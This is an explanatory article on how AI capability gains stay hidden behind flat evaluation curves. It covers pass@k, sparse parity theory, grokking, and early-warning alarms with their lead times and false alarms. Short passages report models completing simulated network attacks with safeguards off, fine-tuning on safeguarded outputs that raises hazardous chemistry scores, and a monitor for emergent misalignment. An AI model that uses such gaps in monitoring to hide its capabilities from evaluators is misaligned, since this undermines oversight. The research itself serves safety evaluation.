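# Detecting AI capability gains that standard evaluation curves do not show

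## How a model can improve while its evaluation curve stays flat

Developers track an AI model by plotting a score against the model's size or the amount of training it has had. This plot is called an evaluation curve, and a stretch where the score barely changes is a plateau. Often a plateau means that learning has stalled or that the task is out of the model's reach. But a model can also make latent progress, which means it changes in ways that bring an ability nearer while the score stays flat. If the ability then appears abruptly on the curve, researchers call this emergence. Latent progress is of practical interest because there are some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, that developers and governments want to know about before models have them.

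### What the curves measure

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. Training consists mostly of next-token prediction, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one later as though training had ended there.

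The training loss is the average penalty for these predictions. Over $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.69 and a token at 0.01 a penalty of 4.6. If the second token rises from 0.01 to 0.02, its penalty falls by 0.69, even though the model would still almost never produce it. Loss on a single token is therefore a sensitive instrument. Loss averaged over billions of tokens is much less so.

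Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, usually report accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. Developers also measure accuracy on held-out examples, which are kept out of training, and this can diverge from the training loss. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tracked small networks learning modular addition (clock arithmetic) through a window in which training accuracy stayed perfect and the training loss varied by only about 6 to 8 per cent. Every run nonetheless reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out sums. Whether progress is hidden always depends on which curve is used, and here an ordinary curve of held-out accuracy would have shown it.

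A language model normally draws its output at random from the probabilities it computes, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The pass rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, write the relation for one problem with pass rate $p$ as

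$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and average it over problems to score a whole benchmark. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, ten attempts give about a 1 per cent chance of any success, and a thousand attempts give 63 per cent. The formula holds for fresh, independent attempts. It does not cover a model that sees why its last attempt failed and tries again.

### Training time and scale

The horizontal axis of an evaluation curve can show either training time or scale. When it shows training time, the points are checkpoints of one network from a single training run. When it shows scale, the points are separate models, each at the end of its own training, ordered by size or by compute (the total arithmetic used in training). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes abrupt changes in individual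 abilities along both axes.

A jump in performance across model scale does not imply a jump during a single training run, or vice versa. A curve across scale shows only each run's final result, so every run could contain a sudden transition that doesn't appear on the curve. Forecasters working across scale fit a trend to finished small models and extend it to a larger model that may not exist yet, while those working within a run must predict how one model will change before its training finishes. Successive commercial releases don't fit neatly into either category, because a new release usually differs from the last in size, data and post-training at once.

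The horizontal axis is only part of what shapes a curve. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability score as

$$A_s(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_\lambda}\left[m(M_s,x,y)\right],$$

the average, over questions $x$ with answers $y$ from a task distribution $\mathcal{D}_\lambda$, of a scoring rule $m$ applied to model $M_s$. The index $s$ can be scale or training time. Change the scoring rule or the mix of questions and the same sequence of models may trace a different curve, with the plateau somewhere else or gone.

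### Five ways a gain stays unseen

Pass-or-fail scoring discards partial progress. In Zhao's simplest case, an underlying score rises slowly with scale, $z_s = a\log s + b$, but the benchmark records 1 if $z_s$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the reported curve stays at zero and then jumps. Britain's AI Security Institute gives a real example in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished, so scoring only completion would give it zero, the same as a model that completed no steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

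Evaluators can detect these gains with a continuous proxy, such as the number of steps completed or the log-probability of the correct answer. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it predicts final success, and the last ten steps of a 26-step attack may require something that the first sixteen do not. Researchers disagree about how many of the emergent abilities reported in the literature result from the choice of metric, and a later section discusses this dispute.

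Averaging over many examples hides a gain that affects only a few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero. The mean loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a plot. Declines can also offset gains in an average. Zhao points out that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can look stagnant while scores on the hard ones rise and scores on the easy ones fall.

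Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a clear instance in a 9-million-parameter network that they trained to add three-digit numbers. The mean loss levelled off at about step 1,000. They split the loss by individual example, then by the direction in which the weights were moving, and grouped examples whose curves bent at the same time. Splitting by example alone picked out the positions of the digits but missed the skill of carrying a one. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only about half the examples involved one. Splitting by direction as well raised that share to 97 per cent, and about a third of the groups showed a breakthrough after the mean loss had levelled off. The method needs very frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, and has so far been demonstrated only on small models. Plotting a separate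 curve for a particular ability takes less computation, but someone has to have thought of that ability beforehand.

An evaluation with too few samples will miss successes that are rare enough. If the pass rate on a hard task rises a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a tester who makes ten attempts at each stage will almost certainly record zero successes both times. The direct solution is to sample many more times, but this takes a lot of compute. To reduce the compute needed, Kazdan and colleagues use a modest number of attempts, with more of them on the hardest problems, to estimate how pass rates vary across a set of problems. They then extrapolate to a larger number of attempts. When a task has one known correct answer, the log-probability the model assigns to that answer gives some of the same information without sampling.

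Weak elicitation can hide a gain because a test always measures a model together with its prompt, tools and token budget. In the simulated network attack, the AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. A lower limit would have produced a lower curve for the same weights. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a narrow set of examples, is a stronger elicitation method than better prompts or larger budgets. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that it raised the scores of several openly available models on hazardous chemistry tasks well above their starting level. Such gains are hard to interpret because fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. In that experiment the training examples came from a stronger model,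 so some of the gain was probably new knowledge.

The last kind of gain appears only in the network's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input), not in any output that a tester could score. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple sequence tasks. Attention, the operation that selects which earlier tokens a transformer uses, improved gradually before the loss suddenly dropped. However, the models often got the easier tokens right during the plateau, so in practice the kinds of gain overlap. Theorists have proved that this sort of hidden progress occurs in parity learning, where the network must work out whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones.

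Researchers have two main tools for examining a network's internals. A progress measure is a number computed from weights or activations that tracks an ability as it forms. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to find out what information they hold. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a 30-million-parameter network to follow chains of relations in an artificial world, then applied a probe to questions the network was still getting wrong. On one version of the task, the probe picked the right answer from forty options 10.2 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. On a version in English-like sentences, it was right 5.6 per cent of the time, barely above the 4.8 per cent achievable by guessing common answers. Both results are weak, and Lam-Muir cautions that a probe can detect information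 the network never uses, so a successful probe does not show that the ability will emerge.

A benchmark can also hide gains when models score near its maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated once scores near the ceiling no longer distinguish the best models. However, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts of correctly solved questions still contain information about capability.

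### What an early warning must deliver

Being able to see latent progress does not mean being able to predict from it. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, because it takes time to build safeguards, secure the weights against theft, and give defenders a chance to patch. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results for the hardest of the institute's simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not solved it in any attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, also from OpenAI, solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. A curve of completion rates would stay flat at zero and then jump to its maximum. Barez and colleagues make the general point that if a small increase in training or scale can bring an ability, then tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model,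 and trends from small models are a limited guide to large ones.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out what a warning would have to deliver, and borrows the standard from forecasting. It starts with lead time,

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}},$$

which makes sense only if the forecaster has defined the event by a fixed criterion. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point and order of data, and waited for each to learn induction, the trick of continuing a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. One alarm watched an internal precursor, a structure that forms before the ability does. Another watched the training loss. Both ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the precursor alarm went off a median of 975 steps ahead, in runs where the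 ability arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the loss alarm a median of 50 steps ahead. The loss alarm was picking up the change as it happened. Howe calls that a nowcast.

A developer can use a nowcast to decide when to stop a run or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it gives no time to prepare, and a high correlation can hide this lack of warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the 24 cases where both the alarm and the event occurred, 16 alarms came at the same step as the event, 4 came earlier and 4 came later, so the median lead was zero.

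An alarm's lead time means little without its false-alarm rate, because an alarm that always sounds will also sound early. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off the alarm among those in which the ability never develops, so measuring it requires such runs. Howe created them by removing either the training data that induction depends on or a layer of the network that it needs. The precursor alarm did not sound in the first batch. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the precursor was useful even without induction, and the alarm sounded in all ten runs where induction could not develop. A company training a frontier model usually has only one run and no comparable runs on which to test an alarm.

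A warning should also include its uncertainty, as a probability or an interval that others can check. If a forecaster issues 90 per cent intervals, about nine in ten should contain the time when the capability actually appears. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a study of early warnings of tipping points, adds that a forecast can be verified only if it has a finite time horizon. A forecast that an ability will appear "eventually" can never be proved wrong. The paper also argues for weighing the consequences of acting on a false alarm against those of missing a real event. For a dangerous capability, this may justify accepting more false alarms, provided users know how often they occur.

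The forecaster must fix all of this before the outcome is known, because anyone who searches enough internal signals afterwards will find one that moved early. One of Howe's measures showed a lead of 34,200 steps in initial tests, then failed on fresh runs under a rule fixed in advance. It raised false alarms, and had mostly been responding to changes Howe had made to the training. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

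## Proof of hidden progress in learning parities

Most evidence for latent progress comes from observing networks as they train, but for one artificial task, sparse parity, there is also a proof. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can spend almost all of its training at close to chance accuracy while the weights it needs to solve the task grow steadily. The task is simple enough that the central case can be checked by hand.

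### The sparse parity task

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel et al., 2023) describes the task as a row of $n$ switches, $k$ of which control a light bulb. Flipping any one of those $k$ switches turns the bulb on or off. The learner sees random settings of the switches, along with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which $k$ switches control it.

In mathematical form, each switch is a bit $x_i$ that equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $S$ is the unknown set of $k$ relevant bits. The label is their product,

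$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

which is $+1$ if an even number of the relevant bits are $-1$, and $-1$ if an odd number are. With 50 bits and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible sets.

The difficulty is that a partly correct guess earns no credit. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the guess by the label gives $x_1^2x_2^2x_3x_4=x_3x_4$, since any bit squared is 1. That product is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, so the guess has zero correlation with the label and is right exactly as often as a coin flip. A guess with no correct bits does equally well. In general, for any guessed set $S'$,

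$$\mathbb{E}\Big[y\prod_{i\in S'}x_i\Big]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S'=S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998, formalizes this difficulty. A learner in this model queries the average of some function over the data, without access to individual examples, and receives an answer that is accurate only to within a tolerance $\tau$. Because different parities are uncorrelated, each query can have a noticeable correlation with only about $1/\tau^2$ of the possible sets. A learner that solves the task with $T$ queries therefore needs $T/\tau^2$ to be at least of order $n^k$, which is little better than trying every set. Gradient-based training is similarly restricted because it relies on noisy averages over examples.

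About $k\log n$ examples are enough to determine the set, so lack of information is not the obstacle. If every label is correct, a learner can find the set quickly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, but this method fails when some labels are wrong. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns noisy sparse parities in time $n^{o(k)}$, meaning time $n$ to a power that grows more slowly than $k$.

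### Learning after a long plateau

Barak and colleagues trained networks on this task with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each batch contained fresh examples, so the networks could not memorise a training set.

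"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" reports experiments with 15 architecture settings. Six were ordinary two-layer networks. Eight used a single neuron that applied a fixed, oscillating function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The last multiplied several weighted sums together. The experiments tested each setting with 10, 20 and 30 bits, $k$ from 2 to 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tried. A small transformer also learned the task, though less reliably and with a different optimiser.

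The number of training steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, where $k$ is the number of bits that mattered. This is close to the statistical-query limit, even though nothing in the setup directed the networks toward a small set of bits. However, this pattern held only for small problems. The exponent increased as $n$ grew, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training maintains this scaling on ever larger problems.

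In almost all settings, error barely changed for most of the run and then fell rapidly. The one exception was large-batch training of wide networks whose neurons raise their weighted sum to the $k$th power, where error fell steadily from the start. Whether progress is hidden therefore depends on the architecture and training settings as well as the task.

Barak and colleagues found evidence that SGD does not spend the plateau searching at random until it hits the answer. A random search is at least as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so some runs would finish very early. With 50 bits and $k=3$, about 50 in every million random searches would succeed on the first guess, but in a million trials of SGD, none finished far ahead of the typical run. When Barak and colleagues restarted training from the same initial weights with different batches, the loss curves and finishing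 times were similar. Learning time therefore depended largely on the initial weights and much less on which examples were drawn.

They also varied the width of a two-layer network, meaning its number of neurons, from 1 to 3 million. If the neurons were independent random searchers, a thousand times as many should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Instead, training time stopped improving beyond a certain width, and the main benefit of extra neurons was fewer very slow runs. Edelman and colleagues later found that width matters more when the training set is limited. In that setting, a wide network is more likely to contain a few neurons whose starting weights happen to suit the relevant bits, and it can succeed with fewer examples. (Small training sets also produce delayed generalisation, where a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones.)

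### How the gradient separates relevant bits

If SGD isn't guessing, it must be getting some signal about which bits matter. The simplest way to see that signal is to take one neuron with output $\hat y=\max(0,\sum_j w_jx_j)$ and set every weight to 1. Its training loss is the correlation loss $-y\hat y$, which is low when the output is large on examples with a positive label and small on the rest. The gradient for weight $i$, averaged over all possible inputs, is

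$$g_i=-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\Big(\sum_j x_j\ge 0\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The gradient on the weight for bit $i$ depends on the product $y\,x_i$. If bit $i$ is relevant, $y$ already contains $x_i$, so the two copies cancel and leave a product of $k-1$ bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, the result is a product of $k+1$ bits. In each case, the gradient measures how strongly this product correlates with the majority vote of all $n$ bits. Mathematicians call such a correlation a Fourier coefficient, and its order is the number of bits in the product.

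The majority vote correlates only weakly with a product of a few bits, and more weakly still as the product gets longer. From the known formula for these coefficients, when $k$ is even and $n$ is odd, the order $k-1$ coefficient is larger than the order $k+1$ coefficient by a factor of exactly $(n-k)/(k-1)$. With 51 bits and $k=4$, the average gradient has size about 0.0011 on each of the four relevant weights and about 0.00007 on each of the other 47, a ratio of nearly 16. (For odd $k$ both coefficients are zero in this symmetric set-up, and the neuron needs a constant added to its sum to break the symmetry.)

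Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these coefficients a Fourier gap. For the majority vote, the gap is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Since averaging $m$ examples leaves random error of order $1/\sqrt m$, a learner needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to detect the gap reliably. In the 51-bit case, each example contributes $-1$, 0 or $+1$ to the gradient on each weight, and the signal on a relevant weight equals the noise at about 380,000 examples.

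SGD doesn't need all those examples in one batch. Each step pushes the relevant weights slightly in a consistent direction, while the noise pushes every weight in random directions that largely cancel. After $t$ steps, the consistent push has moved a relevant weight in proportion to $t$, but the noise has moved it only in proportion to $\sqrt t$. This gradual buildup explains the lack of early winners and why a wider network gains little from having more neurons do the same thing at once. The explanation is approximate because the gradient changes as the weights move, but that change can also help. In ten runs with a single sine-shaped neuron, the Fourier gap tended to grow during training.

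Barak and colleagues used this idea to prove that a two-layer network learns sparse parity. The network starts with random weights of $+1$ and $-1$, and each batch contains on the order of $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, the relevant bits can be distinguished from the others after a single step. The theorem shows that the signal exists and that SGD can use it, but it doesn't explain the long plateaus in the experiments.

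### An exact calculation of the plateau

The analysis of the plateau uses an idealised network called a disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the bits into $k$ equal blocks, each assumed to contain exactly one relevant bit. The network takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the $k$ sums together. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. The relevant weight in each block grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks.

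With $k=3$ and every weight starting at 1, the three relevant weights stay equal. If training follows the average gradient in very small steps, their common value $w$ obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2,\qquad w(0)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(t)=\frac{1}{1-t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weight grows slowly at first, then without limit as $t$ approaches 1, when the error reaches zero.

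Now suppose that each block holds 10,000 bits. The relevant bit contributes $+w$ or $-w$ to its block's sum. The other 9,999 bits, each with weight 1, contribute a random total with a standard deviation of about 100. Let $q$ be the probability that this random total is smaller in size than $w$, so that the relevant bit decides the sign of the sum. If the relevant bit decides in all three blocks, the network's answer is correct. Otherwise at least one block's sign is effectively a coin flip, and so is the answer. The error is therefore

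$$\text{error}=\tfrac12\left(1-q^3\right).$$

The error falls to 49 per cent when $q^3$ reaches 0.02, which means $q\approx0.27$. A normally distributed total with standard deviation 100 lies between $-35$ and $+35$ about 27 per cent of the time, so $w$ must reach about 35, which happens at $t=1-1/35\approx0.971$.

| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $w$ | Error | Average correlation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
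| 0.5 | 2 | 49.9998% | −8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% | −1,000 |
| 0.971 | 35 | 49% | −43,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% | −1 million |
| 0.996 | 250 | 2% | −15.6 million |

The network's error stays above 49 per cent for the first 97 per cent of training, and nearly all of the visible improvement comes in the last 3 per cent. But the relevant weights have already doubled by the halfway point.

The general theorem covers any $k\ge3$. Write $t_{49}$ for the moment when the error drops to 49 per cent, $t_0$ for the moment when it reaches zero, and $n'$ for the number of bits in a block. The share of training that is left once the plateau ends is

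$$\frac{t_0-t_{49}}{t_0}=O\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right).$$

So the plateau takes up a larger share of training as the blocks get bigger, and more so for larger $k$. With $k=4$ and the same 10,000 bits per block, the calculation above gives an error over 49 per cent for about 99.96 per cent of the time. A similar result holds for random starting weights if the product of the relevant weights is positive. Barak and colleagues also proved that SGD with any batch size can train this network in on the order of $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, if the learning rate follows a suitable schedule.

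### Why a smoother score would not help

The theorem is about error, and the training loss in this example does change. The average correlation loss is $-w^3$, so it goes from $-1$ at the start to $-1,000$ at $t=0.9$. But the progress affects the outputs far too weakly for an ordinary evaluation to detect. A tester has to estimate the average loss from examples, and the network's output on a single example is typically around a million in size, positive or negative. At $t=0.9$, it would take about a million examples for the change in loss to equal the sampling noise, and about four million for the change in accuracy to do so. At the halfway point, even the change in loss would take around 20 billion.

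In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues used the hinge loss, which penalises a network unless its output agrees with the label by a set margin. Although this loss is continuous, it stayed flat along with accuracy. A continuous score can show progress that a pass-or-fail result misses, such as when a model completes more steps of a simulated cyberattack without finishing it. It did not help here because an incomplete set of relevant bits has no correlation with the label, so there was almost no partial success to measure.

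### Weight movement as a progress measure

The weights gave a clearer signal. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value,

$$\rho(t)=\max_i\left|w_i(t)-w_i(0)\right|.$$

An observer can compute this progress measure without knowing which bits are relevant. In the exact calculation only the relevant weights move, so the measure equals $w-1$, which is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at $t=0.9$. In real training, noise also makes every weight drift, so the maximum over many weights will grow somewhat even if the network learns nothing.

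For comparison, they also trained on noise. When there was a parity to learn, the measure behaved differently and was clearly distinguishable from the largest of $n$ unbiased random walks, even while loss and accuracy showed no progress. The measure therefore changed before the ability appeared. But they presented this as a preliminary exploration, and did not set an alarm threshold in advance or measure lead times and false alarms. The measure would also be hard to apply to a language model, whose weights move for many reasons unrelated to the ability of interest.

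### Extensions and limits

The proofs assume networks and training setups that differ from those in the experiments. The theorem for two-layer networks needs very large batches and particular starting weights, and the plateau theorem needs a special architecture and a relevant bit in every block. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, narrowed this difference for $k=2$ with a proof for standard SGD that trains both layers at once. In the first phase, the network's output stays small while many neurons learn the relevant bits more or less independently, and the useful part of their weights grows exponentially. In the second phase, that part dominates and the loss falls. The proof still requires batches of slightly more than $n$ examples.

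The length of a plateau also depends on the training method. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) used only the sign of each gradient, ignoring any below a threshold. They proved that with batches of about $n^{k-1}$ examples, learning takes a number of steps proportional to $k\log n$. The total number of examples is about $n^{k-1}$, compared with about $n^{k+1}$ under the earlier theorem for two-layer networks. A plateau that lasts many thousands of small-batch steps might last only a few dozen large-batch steps, so a lead time in steps is hard to interpret without the batch size.

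Other results show that a network can plateau without making useful progress. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies full parity, in which every bit is relevant. It proves that a two-layer network can learn this task in a number of steps polynomial in $n$ if its weights start at random values of $+1$ or $-1$. If the weights start from a Gaussian distribution instead, gradient descent with a little added noise does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. Two runs that differ only in their starting weights could thus both be at chance, with one about to learn the task and the other effectively stuck.

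Edelman and colleagues derived a more general condition from the statistical-query bound. For a network with $r$ weights, trained for $T$ steps with gradient errors of up to $\tau$, if

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta}\le\frac12\binom nk,$$

then there is some parity for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weights remain statistically independent of the correct answer throughout those steps. In that case no probe or progress measure could find anything, because the weights contain no information about the target. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, refined this trade-off by counting only neurons that respond in genuinely different ways, a quantity they call effective width. In their model, for networks that start with non-negative weights, the parity becomes detectable once effective width multiplied by the number of examples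 reaches roughly $n^{k-1}$. Below that threshold, different parities can all produce zero feedback, and the weights feeding the neurons never begin to move.

Both bounds allow the gradient errors to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors in real SGD come from random sampling. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) argue in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that statistical-query bounds are therefore an unreliable guide to SGD, and sometimes too pessimistic. They instead prove limits for plain SGD on targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. When the average gradient is weak compared with the sampling noise, the weights behave much like a random walk, and for a long time they line up with the relevant directions little better than random weights would. Two-layer networks cannot learn periodic targets, which extend parity to continuous inputs,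 in any polynomial number of steps. A flat curve can therefore accompany either steady hidden progress or almost none.

All of this theory concerns artificial targets, and most of it assumes independent random bits. Sparse parity is an extreme case because no simpler pattern helps predict the label. In most language tasks, simpler patterns probably help somewhat, though a few attention tasks are structured similarly to sparse parity. Barak and colleagues left open how often real tasks contain parity-like searches.

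## Controlled experiments: delayed generalisation and long reward plateaus

Researchers have also found long plateaus on tasks such as arithmetic and writing short programs, which, unlike sparse parity, allow some partial success. In these experiments they chose the task and knew what a correct solution looked like, so they could examine a network during the plateau and sometimes change it to find out why it wasn't improving.

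### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used the term "grokking" for a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new examples. They trained small transformers on tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. Each network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about numerical order or size.

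With half of the division table as training data, the network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose for most of the plateau, which developers would normally take as a sign to stop training. Power and colleagues chose settings for this run that made the delay especially long, such as leaving out weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

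The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the operation table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose roughly together. On one operation, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised the training examples but never generalised within the allowed number of steps, even with 95 per cent of the table. The accuracy curves alone would not have shown an observer whether such a run was about to generalise.

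The starting size of the weights can also affect whether generalisation is delayed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on algorithmic ones. Their explanation is that training loss is low for any large enough weights, while test loss is low only for weights in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, but generalises only after the weights shrink.

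### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks solves its task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here was also one training step.)

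The network's method amounts to rotation around a circle. If the numbers 0 to 112 sit at equal intervals around a circle, then rotating by $a$ and then by $b$ ends at $a+b$, and passing 112 leads back to 0, as modular addition requires. The network first turns each input into sines and cosines, $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs using the identity

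$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the matching one for sines. Finally, each candidate answer $c$ receives a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

A cosine is largest when its argument is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14\times8=112$ is one short of 113, a full turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4.

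Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues computed two progress measures for earlier stages of training. For restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output at those frequencies (plus a constant) and measured the loss, which shows how well the circuit would do by itself. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies, kept everything else, and measured the loss on the training examples. A memorised solution is spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect it. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the circuit even for examples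 it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a general method. Training loss did not show the change because both methods gave the right answers on the training pairs. Test accuracy jumped later, during cleanup, as weight decay removed the memorising components. Weight decay favours the general circuit because it fits the training pairs with smaller weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Weight decay is not always necessary, however,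 since the million-step example from Power and colleagues did not use it.

Restricted loss began to fall well before test loss did, but nobody could have computed it at the time because the calculation needs the list of key frequencies. That list came from studying the finished network, and networks trained on the same task can settle on different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen, and they needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network on one task. The measure relies on hindsight even though Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

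### Measures that need less hindsight

Some measures do not require a finished circuit. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* used a kind of probe. At each stage of training, the researchers fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden layer using only the training pairs, then tested it on held-out pairs without ever installing it in the network.

In 20 networks with one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 31, the probe reached 90 per cent held-out accuracy at update 6,500 every time. The networks themselves reached it more than 3,000 updates later, between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The researchers had fixed the observation window before these runs. In transformers, however, the probe was behind the network in all 30 runs when the network passed 50 per cent held-out accuracy. The median lag was 500 to 1,200 updates, depending on the setting. A lead measured in one architecture may therefore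 be absent in another.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested two other candidates on modular arithmetic. The first was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. Earlier research had linked a fall in effective rank to grokking. All their transformers fitted the training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95 per cent test accuracy. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after they reached that accuracy, so it gave no warning. Forcing some weight matrices to have low rank from the start did not speed up grokking, and capping the rank of one of them stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking at all.

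The second measure tracked how periodic the network's hidden units were, a natural choice given the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. It rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked, so an alarm based on it would have been false in all of those runs. A later section covers more recent attempts to forecast when grokking will occur.

### Plateaus in shallow transformers

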